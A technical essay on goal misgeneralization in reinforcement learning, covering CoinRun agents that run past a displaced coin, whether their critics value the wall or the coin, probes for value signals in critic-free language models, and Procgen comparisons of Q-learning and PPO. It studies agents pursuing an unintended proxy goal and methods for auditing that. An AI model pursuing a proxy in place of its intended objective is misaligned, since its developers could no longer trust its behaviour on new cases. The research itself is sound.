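The CoinRun agents ran past a displaced coin. Their critics might have ignored the coin too, or might have valued it anyway. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the agents' behaviour, and the paper's 2022 version added two experiments on the critic. The actor and critic shared most of one network, which had no memory, so both outputs depended only on the current image.

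### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates for each combination of stage and coin visibility. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic had also generalized wrongly, assigning high value to the end of the level instead of the coin.

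The table shows what three different critics would estimate.

| Image | Critic that follows the coin | Critic that follows the end of the level | Accurate forecast for an agent that always runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of level with coin | high | high | high |
| end of level without coin | low | high | zero |
| middle of level with coin nearby | raised | unchanged | raised only if the coin is in the agent's path |

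The results are consistent with a critic that tracks the end of the level. The strongest evidence comes from images of the end without a coin, where the critic predicted a reward that the agent could not collect. The lack of a clear coin effect in the middle of a level is weaker evidence, because even an accurate prediction would hardly change if the agent ignores coins. Given the confidence intervals, there could still be a small effect.

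"The end of the level" covers several things that the images don't separate, including safety. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, describes the critic's output as the discounted probability of finishing the level. With the discount of 0.999 used in both studies, an agent certain to succeed would have a value only 10% lower 100 steps from the coin than at the coin. If the value rises much more steeply as the agent approaches the coin, the rise probably reflects dangers the agent has already passed, so part of it may be unrelated to the wall.

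Langosco and colleagues also computed how sensitive the critic's value estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They used only the size of this sensitivity because its sign was hard to interpret, and they acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat. Sensitivity to small pixel changes doesn't establish what would happen if someone removed the wall.

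### The wall that the agent walks through

In the second experiment, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with this critic would have stayed at the wall, or returned to it after passing through. They interpret the actor as having learned "move right" and the critic as having learned "move to the wall", although the intended goal was the coin. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, a learning system's tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another.

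The evidence about the actor is good. If the 114 cases were independent, an agent that stopped or turned back more than 2.6% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this result. "Move right" therefore predicts this agent's behaviour better than "move to the wall". But all 114 cases are episodes from one trained agent, so another training run might turn out differently.

The claim about the critic is less secure, because a critic predicts return under the current policy and does not rank destinations. In the corridor with the coin in cell 7, cell 6 has the highest value, and the agent collects the reward by leaving it for cell 7. An agent that stayed in cell 6 because of its high value would earn nothing. In training, a correct critic would show a peak just before the coin's usual place, so the peak alone does not mean that the critic assigns a high value to stopping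 there.

To work out which action a critic favours, a tester has to combine its estimates with the reward and the dynamics:

$$\hat q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\big]$$

In this example, a coin is worth 1, and the critic's estimate is 0.95 just left of the wall, 0.40 just beyond it and 0.35 further right. These numbers are invented, but they peak in the same place as the reported estimates. The last column assumes that going right at the wall still earns the coin and ends the episode, as it did in training.

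| Position | Action | $\hat q$ with the real reward | $\hat q$ with the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of the wall | wait | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| left of the wall | go right | 0.400 | 1 |
| beyond the wall | turn back | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| beyond the wall | go right | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Left of the wall, the critic's estimates favour waiting only if the tester uses the real reward. With the training reward, the same estimates favour going right, as the actor did. Beyond the wall, they favour turning back under either reward, so the actor's choice to keep going right does conflict with them.

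However, this mismatch occurs beyond the wall, where neither the actor nor the critic was trained, because training episodes ended at the coin. "Move right" and "move to the wall and stay there" led to the same actions in every training level, so the actor had no chance to learn to turn back, and the critic's estimate beyond the wall is also untested.

The preference for turning back also depends on a forecast error. If there is no coin at the wall, returning there earns nothing, so the correct value is zero on both sides. Training the critic further on these levels with the actor frozen should remove the peak, but the agent would still walk through the wall. If so, the peak would be better described as a forecast error than as the critic's own goal.

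Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could fail in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function. This is possible because the two can generalize differently. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, though, since this critic was also wrong about the coin.

The result may also reflect the different features that actors and critics need. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best action depends only on the current part, but the value also depends on how many parts are left. Similarly, a CoinRun actor mostly needs information about the next obstacle, while the critic needs to estimate how much of the level remains.

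The paper measured this difference in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of games that includes a version of CoinRun. Compared with a shared network, separate networks gave the critic 35% more information about which training level it was in and the actor 20% less. A critic that relies on landmarks and an actor that relies on nearby obstacles would fit the permeable-wall result without either having a separate goal. But this can be only part of the explanation, because in CoinRun the actor and critic shared most of their network and could differ only in how they used its features.

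### A disputed look inside the network

Before these experiments, researchers had examined a network directly to try to find out what the critic valued. *Understanding RL Vision* used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to an output, and identified a feature that detected coins. In one episode, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin.

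jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, applied the same tools to levels with displaced coins. The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the estimate, and several features now responded to coins mixed with other objects. They called the results for the features somewhat inconclusive. In a plot of one episode, they thought it plausible that the estimate reacted to the coin, but its reaction to the wall was far stronger.

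Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that the network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's velocity as grey squares in the top left of the image. The modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares. The network has no memory, so without the squares it can't infer the agent's velocity from a single image. The test therefore changed more than the position of the coin.

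Hilton also noted that jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels both to select features and to measure their contributions. A coin feature could still have contributed to the estimate but been too weak for the method to select. He suggested selecting features on ordinary levels, measuring them on modified ones, and then checking whether the coin feature responded less or the critic gave its response less weight. The authors did not reply in the thread.

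The difference between versions weakens the attribution results but not the two later experiments, because Langosco and colleagues based all their training and test levels on Procgen.

Attribution can also miss some of the ways a network detects an object. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network to make it blind to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them. Changing the object in the level is therefore a more complete test than tracing or editing one feature.

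### A better test

A tester who can edit levels and restart the game from a saved state could proceed as follows.

1. On ordinary levels that the agent has not seen, check that the actor succeeds and that the critic's estimates predict its returns.
2. Move the coin and the wall separately, then together.
3. From each test state, record the critic's estimate, run the actor many times and measure the average return.
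4. Use the critic's estimates and the known dynamics to compute which action they favour, and compare it with the actor's choice.
5. Repeat the whole test on separately trained agents.

In the corridor, four layouts are enough to tell whether the agent's goal is to reach the coin, reach the wall or move right. The agent starts in cell 4, and the table shows which way it would go under each goal.

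| Layout | Goal: coin | Goal: wall | Goal: move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin and wall on the right, as in training | right | right | right |
| only the coin moved to the left | left | right | right |
| only the wall moved to the left | right | left | right |
| both moved to the left | left | left | right |

Moving only the wall distinguishes the goal "move to the wall" from "move right" without sending the agent into a space it has never seen. Moving both the wall and the coin helps identify an agent that recognizes a coin only beside a wall. Such an agent is plausible, since one network mistook a yellow-brown shape for a coin.

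*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls situations like these "proxy-distinguishing". If the tester doesn't know which features to move, the paper's approach suggests searching for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. The tester then has to discard levels where the agent merely gets stuck, since regret is high there too.

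The modified objects must also be visible to the agent. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated a maze experiment by Langosco's team, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose between a yellow gem and a red line. They found that shrinking the images for the network made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. After correcting this, they placed an invisible object in the maze, and an agent heading for the line still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. A tester could use an invisible coin in CoinRun the same way, to estimate how many coins the agent collects by accident.

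**Measured returns.** If the return is either 0 or 1, the standard error of an average over 256 runs, the number that Kazemnejad and colleagues used, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{256}} \le 0.031$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. This is precise enough to show that a critic is wrong to estimate 0.95 at a wall with no coin. It is far too imprecise for comparing neighbouring states in CoinRun, where one step nearer the coin may raise the true value by only 0.1%. The tester should therefore compare actions at points where they lead to clearly different outcomes, or compare states many steps apart.

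The same runs can show how often the agent reaches the wall. If the critic's estimates predict that frequency but not the actual return, the critic is estimating return as if reaching the wall gave the reward. This would be more direct evidence that the critic values the wall than a peak in its estimates during one episode.

**One-step preferences.** Some critics fail even on familiar tasks. In *TPPO*, the language-model critic's accuracy at detecting rises and falls in value started near chance and fell during training, from 50.34% to 45.91%. In a separate comparison with a fixed actor, counting only changes that stood out from the sampling noise raised accuracy only to about 51%. If a critic does no better than this on ordinary levels, a mismatch with the actor on modified levels is no evidence about their goals.

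A tester also needs a case in which the critic should respond to the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with the coin placed randomly in 2% to 11% of levels, and these agents ignored it less often. If the test detects no response to the coin even in the critics of agents that reliably fetch it, the test may not be sensitive enough.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed, the number that sets random choices in training such as the network's initial weights. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, most agents preferred the gem. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others the gem, though most remained competent. The researchers traced much of this variation to the colour channel each network had happened to use to detect the yellow line in training.

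If a training method produced two preferences equally often, five agents would all show the same one about 6% of the time. A sample that small is much more likely to miss a rare preference. In another set of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, and five agents drawn from that set would include it about 1% of the time. These experiments measured only the actors' choices, so how much critics vary between seeds is still untested.

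### Interpreting the results

The table assumes that the tester has completed all five steps. An estimate "follows" a feature if it rises near that feature wherever the feature is.

| Critic's estimates | Actor's behaviour | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| follow the coin | goes to the coin | Both have generalized as intended. |
| follow the coin | goes to the wall or always right | The critic responds to the intended goal, but the actor pursues another. |
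| follow the wall | goes to the wall wherever it is | Both follow the same proxy. The critic indicates the agent's goal even though its reward forecast is wrong. |
| follow the wall | always goes right | The actor and critic have generalized differently, so the critic is a poor guide to the goal. |
| match measured returns even where the agent ignores the coin | goes to the wall or always right | The critic forecasts this policy accurately, so only the behaviour indicates the goal. |
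| fail to predict returns on ordinary levels | any | A mismatch is not evidence of different goals. |
| any | gets stuck or wanders | The agent has lost competence, so the test does not identify a goal. |

If agents trained with different seeds fall into different rows, the tester should report how many fall into each, because no single conclusion applies to the training method.

The published CoinRun results most closely match the case in which the critic's value estimates track the wall and the actor always goes right. But they don't include measured returns, a test with the wall moved to familiar ground, or a comparison across seeds, so they can't show whether the critic responds to the wall itself or how common this difference between critic and actor is.

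Comparing agents across seeds takes the most computing time. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so 100 agents would need about 3,000 hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a smaller maze with simpler objects, which cut one run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. At that rate, 100 agents would need about 67 hours. They acknowledge that such a simple environment may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

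## Agents trained without a critic

The CoinRun tests compared an actor's behaviour with its critic's estimates. An agent trained with REINFORCE or GRPO can't be tested this way because it never had a critic. An auditor can still examine the agent's action probabilities and the activity inside its network, but interpreting either as a value requires extra assumptions.

### What replaces the critic

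When training uses full returns, the critic only has to supply a baseline. The simplest substitute is a running average of recent returns,

$$b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(G - b)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The training program keeps this one number and uses it for every state, although an agent in cell 6 of the corridor normally earns more than one in cell 2. It therefore removes less noise than an accurate critic would.

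With language models, the program can do better by giving the model the same prompt several times. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) samples $K$ answers and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out an answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, so the update stays correct on average. *Back to Basics* (2024) helped popularize such methods. In its experiments on learning from human preferences, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. This result may not carry over to other kinds of agent, since *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages are generally not enough to replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning tasks.

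GRPO keeps each answer's own reward in the average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Keeping the answer's own reward in the baseline only shrinks that reward's distance from the baseline, by a factor of $1 - 1/K$ compared with RLOO. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers earned the same reward. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division.

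### One GRPO update

Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Leaving out the optional penalty for departing from a reference model, the first update after sampling is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

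where $x$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ and $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which has no effect until the policy has moved. The last column of the table gives the factor that multiplies each token's gradient, for some invented lengths.

| Answer | Reward | Tokens | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
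| 1 | 1 | 100 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.00125 |
| 4 | 1 | 400 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.000625 |

Every token in an answer gets the same weight. If answer 2 starts with correct steps and then makes a mistake, the update makes the correct steps less likely too. It also pushes each token of answer 2 four times as hard as each token of answer 3, only because answer 2 is shorter. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length as well.

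The baseline of 0.5 is the average of four rewards. The program computes it without a network and can discard it after the update. If the model gave four more answers to the same problem and earned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the baseline would be 0.25, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Even if the model solved the problem exactly half the time, only 37.5% of groups of four answers would have a baseline of 0.5. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

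Larger groups give more accurate baselines but leave room for fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out the cost for a batch of $B$ answers with $m$ answers per prompt. If the baseline is equally good in every case, the covariance of the update, which measures its noise, is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. The second term grows with $m$, so one answer per prompt would be best if a good baseline were available from somewhere else.

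### Recent models and the return of critics

Training without a critic is common among recent open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO, a critic-free method, to train specialist models for different domains, then combining them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), both versions of Mellum 2, one for following instructions and one for longer reasoning, finished training with a variation of GRPO.

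Other researchers are bringing critics back. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from partial solutions. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between training runs. The researchers replaced these critics with a language model that reasons in text before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent average reward, because a value depends on the actor. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about the actor. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains critics to choose among value categories instead of outputting a single number.

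A critic is also useful for training agents that take many steps, because their attempts vary greatly in length and waiting for a whole group to finish wastes time. The method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore learns from single attempts with the help of a pretrained value model. *Li²SAO* (2026) compared GRPO with a version of this method whose critic was not pretrained. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, and the version with a critic did better on multi-turn agent tasks. The paper's own method uses group averages until the critic has learned enough, then switches to the critic. All these critics produce their value estimates during training.

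### Log-probabilities and stated confidence

When an agent has no critic, an auditor might read its log-probabilities as advantages. This is valid if training included either a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and if training reached the optimum. Recent reasoning models often don't meet these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many training programs for such models now turn the penalty off entirely.

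*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports a test in which three language models solved mathematics problems paragraph by paragraph, with four candidates for each paragraph. One method kept the candidate with the highest log-ratio, meaning the one whose probability had risen most, relative to the base model, through later training. This method averaged 63.5% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random, so the log-ratio did not help find the better step.

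Asking the model for its confidence did little better. In a separate test on four models and two benchmarks, stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.52 for predicting success. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random.

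### Probing for predicted success

A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to predict something from another network's internal activity. To build one for success, the auditor runs the agent several times on each of many prompts, records how often it succeeds, and fits

$$\hat V(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where $h(x)$ is the activity at some layer when the network has read prompt $x$. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the auditor can push the activity along it to see whether the behaviour changes. The prediction is the auditor's construction, not an output of the agent, so a probe is not a value readout. It can show only that the information is there.

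Networks without a critic can contain a lot of information about expected reward. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using a linear probe on the actor's own activity as the baseline. The model averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% after PPO with a separate critic as large as the actor. The probe computed the baseline for each answer from the activity during another answer to the same prompt. When it used activity from the same answer, the average fell to 40.7%. The baseline then depended on the answer being evaluated, which can bias the update. The probe was used only in training, and the experiment did not test whether the actor used this information to generate its answers.

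*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* attempts a causal test. It found that probes can predict success from less than 1% of the units in a layer, and it calls these units value neurons. Before the model starts its answer, the predictions are modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 when using only the length of the question.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO and no critic, setting the top 1% of value neurons in layer 5 to zero cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 1.2%. Doing the same to randomly chosen units left accuracy at 74.4%. In a similar test on layer 2, mathematics accuracy halved, while recall of facts changed by less than 4 points.

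These results show that the model needs those units to reason, but not that it uses an estimate of success. The same collapse would occur if the units carried numbers or intermediate results. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and notes that the chosen units may simply be ones with unusually large activity. A more informative test would raise or lower the predicted chance of success without damaging the rest of the computation, then check whether the model abandons or continues its current approach.

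The same study compared this model with one trained from the same base model by PPO, which normally uses a critic. The two models' value neurons overlapped more than they would by chance. This suggests that the signal comes at least partly from the base model, whichever algorithm is then used to train it.

Other evidence points to an origin outside reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found activity closely matching the one-step errors $\delta$ from which a critic learns, and their interventions supported a causal role for this activity. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token.

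A success probe may also detect how consistent the model's answers are rather than how likely they are to be right. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that activity at the end of a question reflects how concentrated the model's distribution of answers is. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time is often right, so a probe for consistency would usually predict success. An auditor can test for this with questions on which the model almost always gives the same wrong answer, because a probe that tracks consistency would wrongly predict success on them.

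### Information that the agent does not use

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a signal that predicts success can also be used to produce success. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles by writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. The training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning and no critic. The model solved 71% of the puzzles.

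Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct better than chance from early in the solution, and the AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive because a nearly finished solution is easier to judge. Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the activity along the probes' directions, along the average difference between correct and incorrect solutions, and along vectors optimized to make correct final answers more likely. None of these helped consistently. In tests of different sets of attention heads on 256 puzzles, no set corrected more than 5 answers, and those that corrected 5 spoiled 3 or 4 others. The edits did change solution length and the amount of backtracking, so they were not simply too weak to have an effect.

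In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in models as they chose actions. They studied two Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba trained with GRPO and so without a critic, and GPT-OSS-20B, for which OpenAI has not published the training algorithm. In one task, the model moved through a 5×5 grid and saw only the neighbouring cells. In the other, WebShop, it searched a simulated shop for a product that matched an instruction. The researchers used linear probes to rank the available actions from the model's activity. The table shows how often the probe and the model favoured the better action.

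| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

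The WebShop result is more direct evidence about value, because the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product as the average reward over 40 continuations by the same model, which is a Q-value for the model's own policy. In the grid, the target was the shortest distance to the goal on the map seen so far. That distance is not a forecast of the model's return, since a model that will go round in circles whichever way it turns has the same return after either move.

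In both tasks the researchers trained the probe on the correct rankings, an advantage the model did not have. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activity, so it could not plan a route itself. But on such a small grid, a weighted sum of obstacle positions might approximate the correct ranking even if the model had never compared the moves. The probes did rank moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

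### When an edit along the probe has no effect

Pushing the activity along the probes' directions had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. This alone does not prove that the models do not use value. Suppose a layer has two units, $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is unrelated to it. The perfect probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. If the policy's preference depends on $h_1 + h_2$, a push along $(1, -1)$ raises the decoded value by 2 but leaves the choice unchanged. When the value itself rises by 1, the activity moves by $(1, 0)$ and the preference rises too.

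Luo and colleagues' second method looks for this natural movement. From pairs of situations or actions, they collected differences in value $\Delta v_i$ and in activity $\Delta h_i$. Apart from weights on the pairs and a penalty on large entries, they chose the matrix $B$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2$$

In the two-unit example, this recovers $(1, 0)$. In the language models, edits built from $B$ shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. Shuffled or random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

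They then used the probe to select a preferred action and the edit to push the model towards it. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The other four combinations of model and task improved by less. Although the probe played no part in the original model, its estimate is constitutive in this combined system, since overwriting it would change what the model does.

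The successful edit still doesn't isolate value. In the grid, the researchers derived $B$ from pairs of observations that differed in whether a cell was blocked or free, so the edit may have given the model information about obstacles. The result shows that changes that normally accompany value can alter the model's choice. The mismatches show that the model often fails to use the available information to choose the better action.

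### No value output does not mean no goal

A success probe can have the same fault as a critic. If an auditor trains a probe on corridors where the coin is always beside the wall, the probe may learn to respond to either, and its output in other layouts may reflect how it generalizes instead of what the agent pursues. But the auditor can choose a probe's training data, unlike a critic's. The auditor can separate the coin from the wall, train one probe to predict reaching the coin and another to predict reaching the wall, and test both on new layouts. Even if the agent always walks to the wall, both probes may be accurate, because a network can represent where the coin is without using that information to choose a direction.

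An agent trained without a critic has no value estimate to read, but its choices remain the best evidence of its goal. If a REINFORCE agent reaches the coin wherever the coin is, its behavioural objective is to reach the coin. Researchers disagree about whether the training reward becomes an agent's goal, and the absence of a critic doesn't settle that question.

A network trained without a critic can still learn to evaluate outcomes, even though it has no value head. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek-V4's developers had the actor network grade answers against written criteria, and they trained its grading alongside its answers. To find out whether such a network relies on this ability when it acts, an auditor would have to change its judgement of an option and see whether its choice changes too.

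## Comparing value-based and policy-gradient agents on unseen levels

An auditor who wants to infer an agent's reasons from its value estimates might prefer a value-based agent, because its Q-values determine its actions. That choice could mean worse play on new levels, since value-based agents long did worse than policy-gradient agents on the standard test of this ability. Newer Q-learning agents have overtaken PPO on average, though not in every game, and researchers have offered several explanations for why the earlier ones did worse.

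Almost all the policy-gradient agents in these comparisons belong to the PPO family and have critics. The results therefore compare Q-learning with actor-critic learning and do not test REINFORCE.

### What a Procgen score measures

The standard test uses all 16 games of Procgen, the set from which Langosco and colleagues took CoinRun. A program generates each level from a seed, so levels of the same game share their rules but differ in layout, background and object positions. In the usual easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays unseen levels. It receives the game as a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions.

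Games award points on different scales, so researchers usually convert the average return $R$ to a normalized score with two constants for each game:

$$S = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) describes a score of 1 as optimal play and 0 as random play, though 0 only roughly matches random play. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), the zero point comes from agents trained without seeing the screen, and random play scores below zero in most games, for example −0.34 in CoinRun. To summarize all 16 games, many papers report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of a few extreme results.

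An agent's score on new levels depends on how well it learned its training levels and how much of that skill carries over. The generalization gap is the difference between its training and test scores. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that PPO has a significant gap in every Procgen game. But a small gap doesn't show that an agent plays well, because an agent that moves at random does equally badly on both sets of levels.

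Neither number identifies the agent's goal. A low score may only mean that the agent plays badly. In ordinary CoinRun test levels, the coin is still at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs right and ignores coins can get the maximum score.

### How value-based agents have scored

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) started from QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based agent on Procgen, from a 2022 workshop study by Ehrenberg and others. QR-DQN estimates quantiles of the possible returns for each action and takes the action with the highest average. It trailed the agents built on PPO.

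The new agent, EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), learns values much as QR-DQN does but explores differently. On new levels, its median normalized score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. It also beat PPO and IDAAC, the strongest PPO-based method in the comparison, on both measures. EDE and IDAAC were about equal on the plain mean.

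The table gives average returns before normalization for some of the games.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
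| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE and PPO each had the higher average on new levels in eight of the 16 games, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. EDE leads in the summary scores because it won by very large margins in a few games. One of these is BigFish, the only game on which the researchers tuned EDE, but EDE also won easily in Dodgeball.

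Jiang and colleagues name Chaser, Heist, Maze and Miner as games where value-based agents still do much worse, and suggest that the difficulty is long-range planning. The training scores suggest more than one problem. In Miner, EDE hardly learned the training levels, so it had almost no skill to carry over. In Heist, it matched PPO on the training levels and fell behind only on new ones. In CoinRun, EDE had no generalization gap but still scored lower than PPO because it had learned less during training.

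Crafter, an open-world survival game, provides a second comparison. It generates a new world for every episode, so agents train on a practically unlimited number of levels and there is no separate test set. After a million steps, Rainbow, an established deep Q-learning agent, scored 4.3% and PPO scored 4.6%, so value-based learning barely lagged even with ordinary exploration. Rainbow with EDE's exploration scored 11.7%, while the best result in the comparison, 12.1%, came from an agent with a specialized network about a hundred times larger. The main text attributes Rainbow's gain to exploration alone, but the listed settings also include a different way of estimating the return distribution, larger batches and simpler replay, which may account for part of the gain.

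In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported Procgen results for their stabilized Q-learning agent, whose targets cannot reuse an action that has just earned a reward. On new levels, its mean normalized score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The medians were 0.40 and 0.38, and the interquartile means were 0.39 and 0.27. The researchers took the PPO scores from the paper that introduced Procgen instead of training the two agents side by side, and they did not compare their agent with EDE or IDAAC. The largest gains were again in games such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

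### Does exploration explain the lag?

Jiang and colleagues first tested exploration on a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal in a neighbouring corner four steps along the edge. The reward is 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for any other step. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The learners store their values in a table, so a neural network can't be the cause of a poor result.

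The best route in training never leaves the edge, so an agent can play perfectly there without knowing what to do in the rest of the grid. One Q-learning agent explored by sometimes moving at random. Another explored by choosing the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ counts all steps so far and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried. Both agents soon found the best route in training. From the new starting point, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route too, while the agent that explored at random did much worse, even when 90% of its training moves were random.

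The same experiment included a policy-gradient agent without a critic, which is the closest these studies come to testing REINFORCE. With a bonus for randomness, it did better from the new starting point than Q-learning with random exploration, but worse than Q-learning with the bonus for rarely tried actions. The researchers suspected that it benefited from learning from whole episodes, because a single successful episode updates every state along the way. They therefore also tested Sarsa(λ), a value-based method that passes rewards back through the whole episode. At its best setting, it outperformed the policy gradient, although its results varied a lot between runs. On this grid, how an agent explored and how far back each update reached mattered more than whether it learned values or a policy.

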